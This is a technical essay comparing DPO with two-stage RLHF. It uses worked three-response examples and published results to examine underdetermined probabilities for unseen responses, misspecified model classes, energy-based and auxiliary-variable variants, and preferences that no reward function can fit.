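Return to the running example with β = 1, and suppose labellers compare A with B many times but never see C. The population loss has only one term, which reaches its minimum of 0.637 when B's implicit reward exceeds A's by ln 2. As before, this requires π(B)/π(A) to be 1.2. C can have any probability c below 1, provided A and B share the remainder in the ratio 5 to 6. Every policy in this table has the same DPO loss:

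| Probability of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Implicit reward of C minus that of A | Value of the KL-regularised objective under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.450 | 0.540 | −2.89 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.364 | 0.436 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 0.42 (π\*) | 0.263 | 0.316 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 3.90 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 6.30 | −0.16 |

The reference policy's value is 0.49, so some minimisers of the DPO loss are worse than no training at all.

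*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this problem "likelihood underdetermination", meaning that the loss depends on the relative probabilities of the labelled responses but not on their absolute level. It splits the DPO loss into a part that favours the chosen response and a regularising part. The problem comes from estimating the regularising part on only the labelled pairs instead of all pairs.

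If B wins every time, the ratio of B's probability to A's grows without limit, as it does with a single label. In the limit A has no probability, and B and C can share the total in any proportion that leaves B some. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that the ratio behaves the same way across a whole dataset if no response appears in more than one pair and each pair has one label. For any positive β, every global minimiser of the DPO loss then makes the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's infinite relative to the reference policy.

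### The reward model has the same gap

Two-stage RLHF does not avoid the problem. Fit a reward model to the same comparisons of A and B, and set A's reward to zero. The loss fixes B's reward at ln 2 and does not involve C's reward, t, at all. The second stage then has exactly one optimal policy, in which C's probability is

$$\pi(C) = \frac{0.2\,e^{t}}{1.1 + 0.2\,e^{t}}.$$

If C's reward equals A's, C gets a probability of 0.15, and if it equals B's, C gets 0.27. The true reward, ln 4, gives 0.42. As t runs over all real numbers, C's probability takes every value strictly between 0 and 1, and A and B share the rest in the ratio 5 to 6. These are the policies that minimise the DPO loss. There are many of them because the comparisons do not determine the reward function, even though the KL penalty guarantees a single optimum for each one.

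Something other than the comparisons must therefore determine C's reward, and one possibility is the starting point of training. Suppose training adjusts a separate reward for each response, starting from zero. Gradient descent lowers A's reward by 0.35, raises B's by the same amount and leaves C's at zero, so the second stage gives C a probability of 0.205. DPO ends at the same policy if it starts from the reference policy and adjusts a separate score for each response. Both methods give C about half the probability it has under π\*, because training doesn't change C's reward or score.

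Ridge regularisation fixes C's reward explicitly by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared rewards. As Fang and colleagues note, this makes the fitted reward function unique and finite whatever the labels. When only A and B are compared, the penalty sets C's reward halfway between theirs. As the penalty weight shrinks to zero, C's probability under the optimal policy again approaches 0.205. If B wins every comparison, the penalty weight determines the gap between A's and B's rewards. When the loss is an average over comparisons, a weight of 0.1 gives a gap of 1.6, and a weight of 0.01 gives 3.4.

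*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes a similar remedy, which alters the table of wins and losses so that the graph is always strongly connected. Both remedies produce a unique answer by adding an assumption, which is wrong in the example because C is better than both A and B.

In a real model, the network's shared weights supply most of the missing information. They are used to score every response, so labels on A and B, and on other prompts, also affect C. The resulting reward for C may be correct, but this isn't guaranteed. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, by Han and colleagues, describes the ambiguity that remains. A comparison constrains the weights only through the difference in implicit reward between its two responses. If a change to the weights preserves all of these differences, labels on the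 same pairs cannot distinguish the old weights from the new ones, however many are collected, even though the change may alter C's probability.

### Does DPO have more solutions than two-stage RLHF?

A theorem in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the claim that the two methods have the same gap. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the reinforcement learning algorithm they use for the second stage of RLHF. The theorem states that the policies two-stage RLHF can return are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss, so DPO would have solutions that RLHF lacks.

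The first half of the proof, that each RLHF solution minimises the DPO loss, follows because a policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of its implicit reward.

To show that DPO has additional solutions, Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses and a single label, which prefers y₁ to y₂:

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
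| Two-stage RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a policy gives y₁ and y₂ the probabilities a and b, its DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is zero whenever b is zero and a is positive. The remaining probability can therefore go to y₃ without changing the loss. Two-stage RLHF gives y₃ no probability, because the closed form multiplies y₃'s reference probability, which is zero, by a finite number.

Zeng and colleagues generalise the counterexample by giving y₁ probability α and y₃ probability 1 − α. They explain the theorem by saying that DPO drops the constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward function. But when every reference probability is positive, any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the constraint excludes none of these policies.

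The counterexample therefore depends on the zero in the reference policy. If that zero becomes 0.001, with the remainder split equally between y₁ and y₂ and β still at 1, a reward model that scores y₃ about 8.4 higher than y₁ makes y₃ nine times as probable as y₁. It fits the label as well as any other reward model, since the label does not involve y₃. As y₂'s reward falls without limit, which the single label requires under either method, RLHF also approaches the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9).

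Language models assign every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so the two solution sets are the same if both models can take any form and training is exact. The first half of the theorem still holds for language models, but the claim that one set is a proper subset of the other does not.

y₂ ends with no probability because there is only one label, but that is not why the probability of y₃ is undetermined. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a minimiser of the DPO loss gives a response in the data zero probability exactly when the reference policy does. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, so each response has some chance of winning. If there were labels in both directions, y₂ would therefore keep some probability, but y₃ could still have any share.

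Xu and colleagues also make a practical argument that does not depend on the zero. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses outside the dataset, and the KL penalty applies to them directly. The DPO loss, by contrast, contains only responses from the dataset. In a small synthetic test, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23.

The penalty limits the damage from a moderate error in C's reward, but DPO produces the same policy if its implicit reward for C contains the same error relative to A and B. So the argument favours two-stage RLHF only if a reward network makes smaller errors on unseen responses than a policy network does, which depends on how the networks generalise. Xu and colleagues themselves trace the reward model's errors to the narrow coverage of the preference data.

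### An energy-based model with a unique fit

*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case against a unique optimum. It starts from the fact that only π\* has an implicit reward equal to the true reward plus some function of the prompt, a property it calls "slope-1 linearity". It then argues that the DPO loss may have many minimisers, only one of which is π\*.

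Their main proposition is that if a response y\* never appears in any sampled pair and the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimiser, then the loss has more than one. As the running example shows, this is because we can take any minimiser, move some probability to y\*, and scale down the probabilities of all the other responses by the same factor. Every ratio between compared responses stays the same, and so does the loss.

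Responses can be any length, so a finite dataset always omits some of them. The proposition therefore applies to every real dataset when the policy can take any form. Hong and colleagues add that no one knows a necessary and sufficient condition for a unique fit when there are infinitely many candidate responses.

They also looked for the problem in a trained model. After DPO training, they measured the implicit rewards of responses that people would almost never prefer because they were written for other prompts. Under π\*, these rewards should be far below those of ordinary rejected responses, but they were not substantially lower. This is good evidence that DPO had not reached π\*, but weaker evidence of harm, because the reference policy already gives such irrelevant text a tiny probability, and the model would rarely produce it even if that probability doubled.

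Their alternative replaces the Bradley-Terry model with an energy-based model, which assigns each item a number called its energy and makes low-energy items more probable. The energy here is minus the reward. The model describes the probability p(y|x) that people would prefer response y to all other responses at once:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

The model to be fitted, q, has the same form as p, with the implicit reward in place of the true reward. Maximum likelihood fitting minimises the average of −log q(y|x) over responses drawn from p. By Gibbs' inequality, the minimum occurs only when q equals p. The implicit reward then equals the true reward up to a constant, so the policy is π\*.

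In the running example, people would pick A, B and C as the best of the three with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. With β = 1, q is proportional to each response's probability under the policy divided by its reference probability. Matching q to p therefore requires these ratios to be in the proportion 1:2:4. Only π\* satisfies this, so C's share is now determined.

The model only makes sense if the sum over all responses is finite. Hong and colleagues ensure this by assuming that people could only prefer a finite set of responses, and that every response outside the set has a reward of minus infinity. This is a strong idealisation, because a language model always gives some probability to responses outside the set, so its expected reward would be minus infinity.

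The uniqueness comes mainly from a change in the data, because the theorem compares an energy-based model with complete data to a Bradley-Terry model with incomplete data. Fitting the energy-based model requires samples of the response that people prefer to every alternative, and such samples would contain information about C. Labellers who had seen only A and B could not have supplied them. If labellers had compared C with A or B, the Bradley-Terry fit would have been unique too.

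### From the ideal model to the EPA loss

No one can compute the sum over all responses or collect people's favourites among them. Hong and colleagues therefore approximate the fit with a loss called Energy Preference Alignment (EPA). For a labelled pair, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EPA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_w)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y_w)} + e^{\hat r(x,y_l)} + \sum_{j} e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}\right].$$

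The responses y_j are "weak negatives", which are chosen and rejected responses to other prompts in the same training batch, so they require no extra data collection. The rejected response y_l is a "strong negative" because it addresses the prompt. A more general version of the loss allows several strong negatives.

Without the weak negatives, the formula is the DPO loss. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) treats DPO as a way to fit an energy-based model, with two candidates in each comparison. Both methods therefore use an energy-based model, and EPA differs from DPO in using a larger set of candidates.

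The theoretical support comes from earlier work on fitting such models. A loss of this type recovers the correct model if the winning responses are samples from p, the negatives come from a particular kind of random perturbation of the winners, and the numbers of both grow without limit. EPA meets none of these requirements exactly:

- **Winners.** The chosen response is the better of two, or the best of four, and not a sample of people's favourite among all responses. Hong and colleagues reply that only finitely many responses could be better, but this puts no bound on the error.
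- **Negatives.** Responses to other prompts do not come from the perturbation in the theorem. Hong and colleagues point out that the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and choose the negatives by a rule of thumb.
- **Numbers.** The experiments use between one and ten weak negatives per labelled pair.

A 2024 version of the abstract stated that EPA's approximation error almost surely vanishes with enough negatives. The 2025 version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, omits that sentence and calls EPA a "simple yet scalable objective function".

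EPA does not have a unique minimiser either. The weak negatives only add positive terms to the denominator, so for any policy the EPA loss is at least as high as the DPO loss. The difference disappears as the probabilities of the weak negatives go to zero. If the policy can take any form, the lowest EPA loss therefore equals the lowest DPO loss, as long as no response to another prompt is also among the compared responses to this one. The EPA minimisers are the DPO minimisers that give the weak negatives zero probability.

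This is an improvement, since irrelevant text should have almost no probability. But the probability of a response that appears neither in a comparison nor as a weak negative is as unconstrained as before, and the proposition about never-sampled responses applies to EPA as much as to DPO. If labellers compare only A and B, and training adds text written for another prompt, the EPA loss still does not depend on C's share of the probability. Hong and colleagues describe the weak negatives more modestly when they analyse the gradient, as a regularisation term that stops training from making irrelevant responses more likely.

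### Results on UltraFeedback

Hong and colleagues tested EPA on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt and labels from GPT-4. They started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. For every method in the main comparison, they set β = 0.01, trained for three passes over the data, and kept whichever of the three checkpoints scored best on MT-Bench.

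MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to score conversations from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo serves as both baseline and judge. Before preference training, the model had a length-corrected win rate of 8.2% on AlpacaEval and a score of 6.44 on MT-Bench. The table gives the results after training, with the AlpacaEval win rate first:

| Weak negatives | One rejected response | Three rejected responses |
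|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4%, 7.55 (DPO) | 17.3%, 7.50 |
| 1 | 21.1%, 7.29 | – |
| 2 | 19.2%, 7.71 | 22.0%, 7.58 |
| 4 | – | 21.3%, 7.58 |
| 6 | 16.6%, 7.57 | 24.0%, 7.35 |
| 8 | – | 24.5%, 7.19 |
| 10 | – | 23.6%, 7.43 |

The version with one rejected response and two weak negatives beat DPO on both benchmarks. Three other methods trained on the same pairs did worse than DPO, with win rates between 12.6% and 14.6%. The version with two weak negatives and no rejected response scored 9.4% and 6.57, barely better than the starting model.

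EPA also took longer to overtrain. DPO's MT-Bench score began to fall quickly after the first pass, while EPA's peaked at the end of the second. When Hong and colleagues varied β, EPA scored higher than DPO at large KL divergences from the reference policy, but the two were indistinguishable at small ones. They describe EPA's greater use of computation and memory as a major drawback.

These results support adding weak negatives to DPO in practice, at least for this model and dataset, but they do not support the explanation in terms of a unique fit. If more negatives brought the policy closer to π\*, scores should improve steadily as their number grows. Instead, with one rejected response, the win rate peaks at one weak negative and has dropped below DPO's by six. With three rejected responses, the setting with the highest win rate also has the lowest MT-Bench score.

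Another comparison in the same work counts against that explanation. Adding a constant margin to the DPO loss, so that the chosen response has to win by more, raised DPO's win rate to 22.3%, above the 19.2% for EPA without a margin. With the same change, EPA reached 23.0%, and the two methods scored almost equally on MT-Bench, at 7.67 for DPO and 7.68 for EPA. A margin changes the target ratios between compared responses, but it does not determine the probability of a response that no one compared.

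## The case that limited models drive the two methods apart

The shared optimum depends on the models being able to represent π\* and the true reward. The policies or rewards that a network can represent form its class. A class is realisable if it contains the target function and misspecified if it does not. When either class is misspecified, two-stage RLHF and DPO can return different policies even with unlimited data, because each method produces a different approximation.

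### A policy with one adjustable number

Take the running example with β = 1, and suppose the network can only raise or lower the log-weight of B by some amount θ:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{(0.5,\; 0.3\,e^{\theta},\; 0.2)}{0.7 + 0.3\,e^{\theta}}.$$

A and C always keep their reference ratio of 5 to 2. Under π\* the ratio is 5 to 8, so no value of θ gives π\*.

Suppose two-stage RLHF has learned the reward exactly. Its second stage then looks for the θ with the highest value of the KL-regularised objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives

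$$\theta = r(B) - \Big[\tfrac{5}{7}\,r(A) + \tfrac{2}{7}\,r(C)\Big] = \tfrac{3}{7}\ln 2 \approx 0.297.$$

So B's log-weight rises by B's reward minus the weighted average reward of A and C, where the weights are how often the reference policy produces each one. C is the best response, but its probability falls from 0.20 to 0.18 because this policy can only raise B's probability by lowering A's and C's together.

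DPO fits choice probabilities instead. The implicit reward of B exceeds those of A and C by the same amount, θ, so the policy predicts that B beats either of them with probability σ(θ). The true probabilities are 2/3 against A and 1/3 against C. The loss is lowest when σ(θ) equals the average of these two, weighted by how often labellers see each pair. If both responses in a pair are sampled from the reference policy, labellers see B paired with A 2.5 times as often as with C. The average is then 4/7, and θ = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288. If the three pairs are equally frequent, the average is 1/2, θ is zero, and DPO returns the reference policy unchanged.

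| Training | θ | Probabilities of A, B and C | Value under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the exact reward | 0.297 | 0.453, 0.366, 0.181 | 0.495 |
| DPO, pairs from the reference policy | 0.288 | 0.455, 0.364, 0.182 | 0.495 |
| DPO, three pairs equally frequent | 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.485 |
| DPO, almost all pairs B against C | −0.693 | 0.588, 0.176, 0.235 | 0.408 |

When the pairs are sampled from the reference policy, DPO comes very close to RLHF here because both methods average over the same alternatives. RLHF averages reward gaps, while DPO averages preference probabilities and then converts the result into a gap, and the two calculations nearly agree when the gaps are small. If all the rewards were five times as large, RLHF would give θ = 1.49, but DPO would give only 0.85.

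An unrestricted policy can fit every pair exactly, so the pair frequencies would not affect it here. A limited policy has to accept a worse fit on some pairs to get a better fit on others, and the frequencies determine how much weight each pair gets.

### Four combinations of reward model and policy

Shi and colleagues analyse every combination of adequate and limited classes, with unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference policy. The running example can illustrate all of them. Let a limited reward model, like the limited policy, be able to change only B's number, and let the three pairs be equally frequent. The last two columns give the value of each method's policy under the true reward:

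| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | 0.642 | 0.642 |
| Adequate | Limited | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Limited | Adequate | 0.485 | 0.642 |
| Limited | Limited | 0.485 | 0.485 |

When only the policy class is limited, RLHF can't do worse than DPO on the objective used to compare them, because it recovers the true reward and then picks the policy in the class that scores best on that objective. DPO picks the policy that best predicts people's choices, which may be a different one. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF can do strictly better, using three responses with rewards r, r and 0, a uniform reference policy, and a policy class in which the log-weight of the worst response is always midway between those of the other two. Such a policy can make the worst response less likely only by favouring one good response over the other. This improves the fit on one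 pair, worsens it equally on another, and also worsens it on the pair of good responses, which people choose equally often. DPO therefore stays at the uniform policy however large r is. When r is large enough compared with β, RLHF picks one of the good responses arbitrarily and gives the worst one very little probability.

When only the reward model is limited, DPO has the advantage instead. In the same three-response problem, a reward model with the midway restriction learns a constant reward, so RLHF returns the reference policy, while DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches π\*. Reward models smaller than the policy are not unusual. Shi and colleagues cite an OpenAI system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

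If both classes are limited in the same way, the two methods fit the same functions to the same choices and return the same policy. If one class is larger than the other, either method can produce the better policy, but the constructions that prove this are rather delicate. In one, the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly scores one of two equally good responses above the other. It predicts choices worse than DPO's implicit reward does, yet it leads to a better policy, with a value of 0.73 against 0.67. In another, a larger reward class makes RLHF overshoot, and its policy is worse than DPO's by about 0.000005. Shi and colleagues conclude that the performance gap reflects the quality of the two learned rewards, but the first construction shows that quality here can't simply mean accuracy in predicting choices.

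Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, which makes DPO an online method, helps in some of these cases. Suppose the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, the midway restriction applies, and the log-weight gap between the first two responses is capped at 4. Offline DPO gives the best response a probability of about 59%, because it is also trained on the comparison between the two worse responses. Online DPO rarely samples that comparison, so the gap reaches the cap and the best response gets a probability of 87%.

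With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO still converges to the uniform policy, which has a value of 8, although the best available policy has a value of about 9.9. This happens even with PILAF, a sampling scheme that makes the DPO gradient approximate the gradient of the KL-regularised objective. The approximation is good only when the implicit reward gaps are already close to the true ones, and a limited policy may be unable to bring them that close.

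### Tests on GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward. RLHF with an adequate reward model used this reward directly, while RLHF with a limited one used a network with only the last block and output layer trainable. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. In the second stage of RLHF, they replaced PPO with a regression that matches the policy's implicit reward gaps to the reward model's gaps on fresh responses. This regression has the same gradient as the KL-regularised objective, up to a constant factor.

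Across three random seeds, RLHF did better when only the policy was limited. DPO did better when only the reward model was limited and also when both were, and Shi and colleagues attribute the latter result to an especially weak reward model. When neither was limited, RLHF's advantage grew as they scaled the true reward up from 0.4 to 4, as the PILAF analysis predicts.

In the experiments with a limited reward model, DPO had better information than RLHF. The DPO runs were online and used exact preference probabilities from the true reward for each new pair of responses, while RLHF used only a poor approximation of that reward. A win for DPO there shows little more than that access to the true reward is valuable. The result for the limited policy is more useful, because both methods had access to the true reward and RLHF still won.

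### DPO as a projection

The effect of pair frequencies in the running example is general. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, explain it geometrically. Think of each reward function as a point in a space with one coordinate for every possible response to every prompt. The implicit rewards that a policy class can express form a surface in this space. For the one-parameter policy the surface is a line, since, apart from an added constant, only B's coordinate can change. DPO returns the point r on the surface that is closest to the true reward, where the distance is

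$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\big).$$

Here n is the number of times labellers compare the two responses, p\* is the true choice probability and p_r is the choice probability under r. If the true reward lies on the surface, the counts don't matter because the distance there is zero. Otherwise, changing the counts changes which point is closest, and therefore the policy.

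DPO with a limited policy can do worse than no training. Gopalan and colleagues take three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference policy, and a policy with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. This policy can make the second response, which is the best, more likely only by making the first less likely. Suppose labellers compare the first response with the third 50 times and each of the other pairs five times. Most comparisons then favour the first response, and the policy can fit them only by raising θ. DPO ends at θ = 0.40, where the best response is the least likely of the three, with probability 0.21, and the expected reward drops from 1 to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO ends at θ = −0.43 and the expected reward rises to 1.17.

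The calculation uses exact choice probabilities, all three pairs appear in the data, and the reference policy gives every response the same probability, so sampling noise and missing comparisons can't explain the failure. RLHF with the exact reward could never lower the expected reward, because it can keep the reference policy, which incurs no penalty.

It is less clear how much this matters for language models. Gopalan and colleagues argue that misspecification is typical because a network has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses. A network therefore probably can't represent π\* exactly, but we can't tell from this how large the misfit is on the responses a model might plausibly produce.

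### Adding slack to the implicit reward

AuxDPO, the correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response. If these numbers could take any value, they could fit the data by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only values of δ that, when added to the reward, leave RLHF's best policy unchanged to a first approximation.

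In the running example, this constraint makes the δ for B equal to the average of the δs for A and C, with weights 5/7 and 2/7. The extra numbers can then fit the difference between A and C, which the policy cannot represent. This leaves θ to fit the gap between B and the weighted average of A and C. The best fit is θ = 0.297, the same as RLHF with the exact reward, whether or not the three pairs are equally frequent.

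In general the agreement is only approximate. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it holds when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference, but their three-response test appears to fall outside this range. In that test, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.50 with both sets of counts and raises the expected reward to 1.20. The reported DPO results correspond to β = 1, where the KL-regularised objective is highest at θ ≈ −1, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only about half as far as it should.

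A bigger difficulty arises with large networks, because the constraint contains one equation for every trainable weight, while δ has only two entries for every labelled pair. With 8 billion weights and far fewer pairs, the only exact solution will usually be δ = 0, which is ordinary DPO. The implementation for large models instead uses a penalty to enforce the constraint loosely on each batch, and adds another term to keep δ away from zero. So I would not read the benchmark results as a direct test of the theory.

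Those results are still good. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on two benchmarks, once with training data from the same benchmark and once with training data from UltraFeedback. AuxDPO ranked correct or preferred answers above the alternatives more often than DPO in all twelve combinations. Llama 3.1 8B also generated its own answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 39.3% after training on the same data with AuxDPO.

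They also varied how much of each network they trained. AuxDPO's advantage was large when this was only the last layer or a small adapter, as expected if misspecification were the problem. None of the comparisons included a model trained with two-stage RLHF, so it is unknown whether AuxDPO brings a language model closer to the RLHF solution.

### How much data each method needs

Models can also fall short because they have too few comparisons to learn from, even when both classes are adequate. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound the resulting loss for rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-weights are linear in d_P features. They measure how far the expected reward falls below the highest possible, ignoring the KL penalty. Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a term due to the penalty, the bounds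 for n comparisons are

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

DPO's bound grows as β shrinks, while the term due to the penalty shrinks with β. The best trade-off is to choose β in proportion to √(d_P/n), which makes DPO's bound √(d_P/n). The two bounds then differ only in the number of features, so RLHF has the advantage if the reward is simpler than the policy.

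With β fixed, DPO's bound falls faster as n grows, and Nika and colleagues infer that DPO should do better with enough data. I doubt this difference is real. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, both methods solve the same logistic regression and reach the same policy, so the different rates must come from how the bounds were derived. Shi and colleagues also note that the two methods need the same number of samples in that setting.

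Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that the reward model can match only to within ε, while the policy class still contains π\*. RLHF's bound then rises by 2ε, which more data doesn't reduce, while DPO's extra term can shrink along with β. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' result for a limited reward model and an adequate policy.

Why might a reward be simpler than a policy? A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token before it knows what will follow. Shi and colleagues write the best next-token probabilities as the reference probabilities multiplied by e^(q/β). For the last token, q is the reward of the response. For an earlier token,

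$$q(\text{token}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{next}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(q(\text{next})/\beta\big)\Big].$$

Suppose responses B and C in the running example start with the same word, and A starts with a different one. The reward model needs only the values 0, ln 2 and ln 4. The policy also needs a weight for the shared first word, which is ln((0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4)/0.5) = ln 2.8. This weight depends on the rewards and reference probabilities of every possible continuation. In a long response, the policy needs such a weight for every token.

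### A sparse reward that the policy makes dense

Shi and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about a task with two tokens. Each first token has d features, and only k of them, far fewer than d, affect the reward directly. A second term in the reward depends on both tokens. The reward model can therefore use a weight vector for the first token that is mostly zeros. The policy's weights for the first token must also include the second token's expected contribution, which the construction makes depend on many features, so the policy's weight vector is dense.

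To isolate the effect, Shi and colleagues give both methods the correct weights for the second token. They measure the average squared error in the learned reward gaps. A reward model with a penalty that favours zero weights has an error of at most order √(k log d / n), while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, and ignoring constants, these bounds are 0.03 and 0.10.

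This is a genuine separation, but it has limits:

- As n grows, d/n falls faster than √(k log d / n). With these values of d and k, the bounds separate the methods only up to about a million comparisons. For the value of the resulting policies, where RLHF's bound is weaker, the limit is nearer 50,000.
- The advantage comes from the sparsity penalty. For an ordinary reward model without one, the error bound is also of order d/n.
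- A more elaborate version of DPO could calculate the second token's expected contribution from the features and the reference policy, subtract it, and search for a sparse remainder. The lower bound effectively treats that contribution as unknown.

In a less artificial comparison using GPT-2 Large, Shi and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting network on between 1,000 and 9,000 labelled pairs. They ran the comparison with two sets of labels, one marking the better response and the other the safer one. Both methods reached at least 85% accuracy on the training data. With fewer pairs, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. This supports the idea that rewards are easier to learn, though it doesn't show that sparsity is the reason.

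### Matching classes, different results

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that two-stage RLHF and direct fitting give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and optimisation is exact. Their version for DPO, with a reference policy, also assumes that the policy class contains the unrestricted optimum. The result holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage. It makes the reward model seem unnecessary, since the model can lose information about people's choices but cannot add any.

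Their experiments nonetheless found a large gap. They trained Pythia models to summarise text, starting the reward model and the policy from the same network and using the same human comparisons. For the online method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and DPO then trained on the best and worst. Both methods therefore used the same loss and optimiser, and differed only in the pairs they trained on. With GPT-4o as judge, the online method won by 10 to 12 percentage points. A round of online training without any new human labels also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

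Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence against several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples contain new information | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the same human comparisons |
| Offline DPO stays less close to the reference policy | Both methods used the same regulariser, and in earlier work an explicit KL penalty closed only part of the gap |
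| More samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the online training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single policy |

They also found that a reward model that gives the whole response one score predicted held-out human choices better than one that adds up token log-probabilities, as a policy does. Measuring those log-probabilities against a reference policy, as DPO does, made predictions even less accurate. The models ranked in the same order when each had to pick the best of many new summaries. The single-score model's advantage therefore doesn't come only from handling unfamiliar responses better, since it also appeared on familiar data.

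Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Even if two networks can represent the same functions, training tends to need fewer examples to find simple functions. The first stage of RLHF therefore finds a fairly simple reward, and the second stage has to search only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under a further assumption of realisability, the two methods would agree again if DPO could restrict its search in the same way. This mechanism provably operates in the sparse two-token task.

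If the explanation is right, the gap should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. To compute this score, a reward model would in effect need the human summary, and a policy that had that summary could copy it. Online training gave no improvement on this task, but a second pass of offline DPO gave a small one, so the models could still improve.

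Both results fit the hypothesis, but the ROUGE-L result can be explained more simply. The reward model isn't given the human summary, so it probably can't predict the score well, and a poor reward model wouldn't help under any of the explanations. The two-word test is more convincing, though it also replaced human labels with labels from GPT-4o.

A stronger test would vary the amount of data. If the hypothesis is right, DPO should catch up given enough comparisons, because the data would determine the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues trained on increasing fractions of their dataset and found that the gap stayed roughly constant. They suggest that summarisation needs far more comparisons than the dataset contains. That is plausible, but it leaves the prediction untested.

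## The case that no reward function fits the preferences

Larger models don't help if people's choices don't come from a reward function. They fix only the misfit in the previous section, because a large enough network can express any reward function. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response one number, so with three responses, only two independent differences have to account for three choice probabilities.

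### Log-odds that must sum to zero

Let ℓ(A, B) be the log-odds that people prefer A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is r(A) − r(B), so the rewards cancel around any three responses:

$$\ell(A,B)+\ell(B,C)+\ell(C,A)=0.$$

In the running example the three terms are −ln 2, −ln 2 and ln 4. Any two of the probabilities therefore fix the third. If C beats B with probability p and B beats A with probability q, a formula equivalent to one given by Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, makes the probability that C beats A

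$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

A cycle breaks this rule. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. The log-odds are then 0.85 each and sum to 2.54.

Preferences with a consistent order can also fail to fit the formula, as Wills and colleagues point out. Suppose people rank C above B and B above A, and the better response wins 90% of the time in all three pairs. Given the other two rates, the formula requires C to beat A 98.8% of the time. The log-odds sum to −2.20, which is almost as far from zero as in the cycle. A labeller who knows the right order but answers one question in five at random would produce these numbers.

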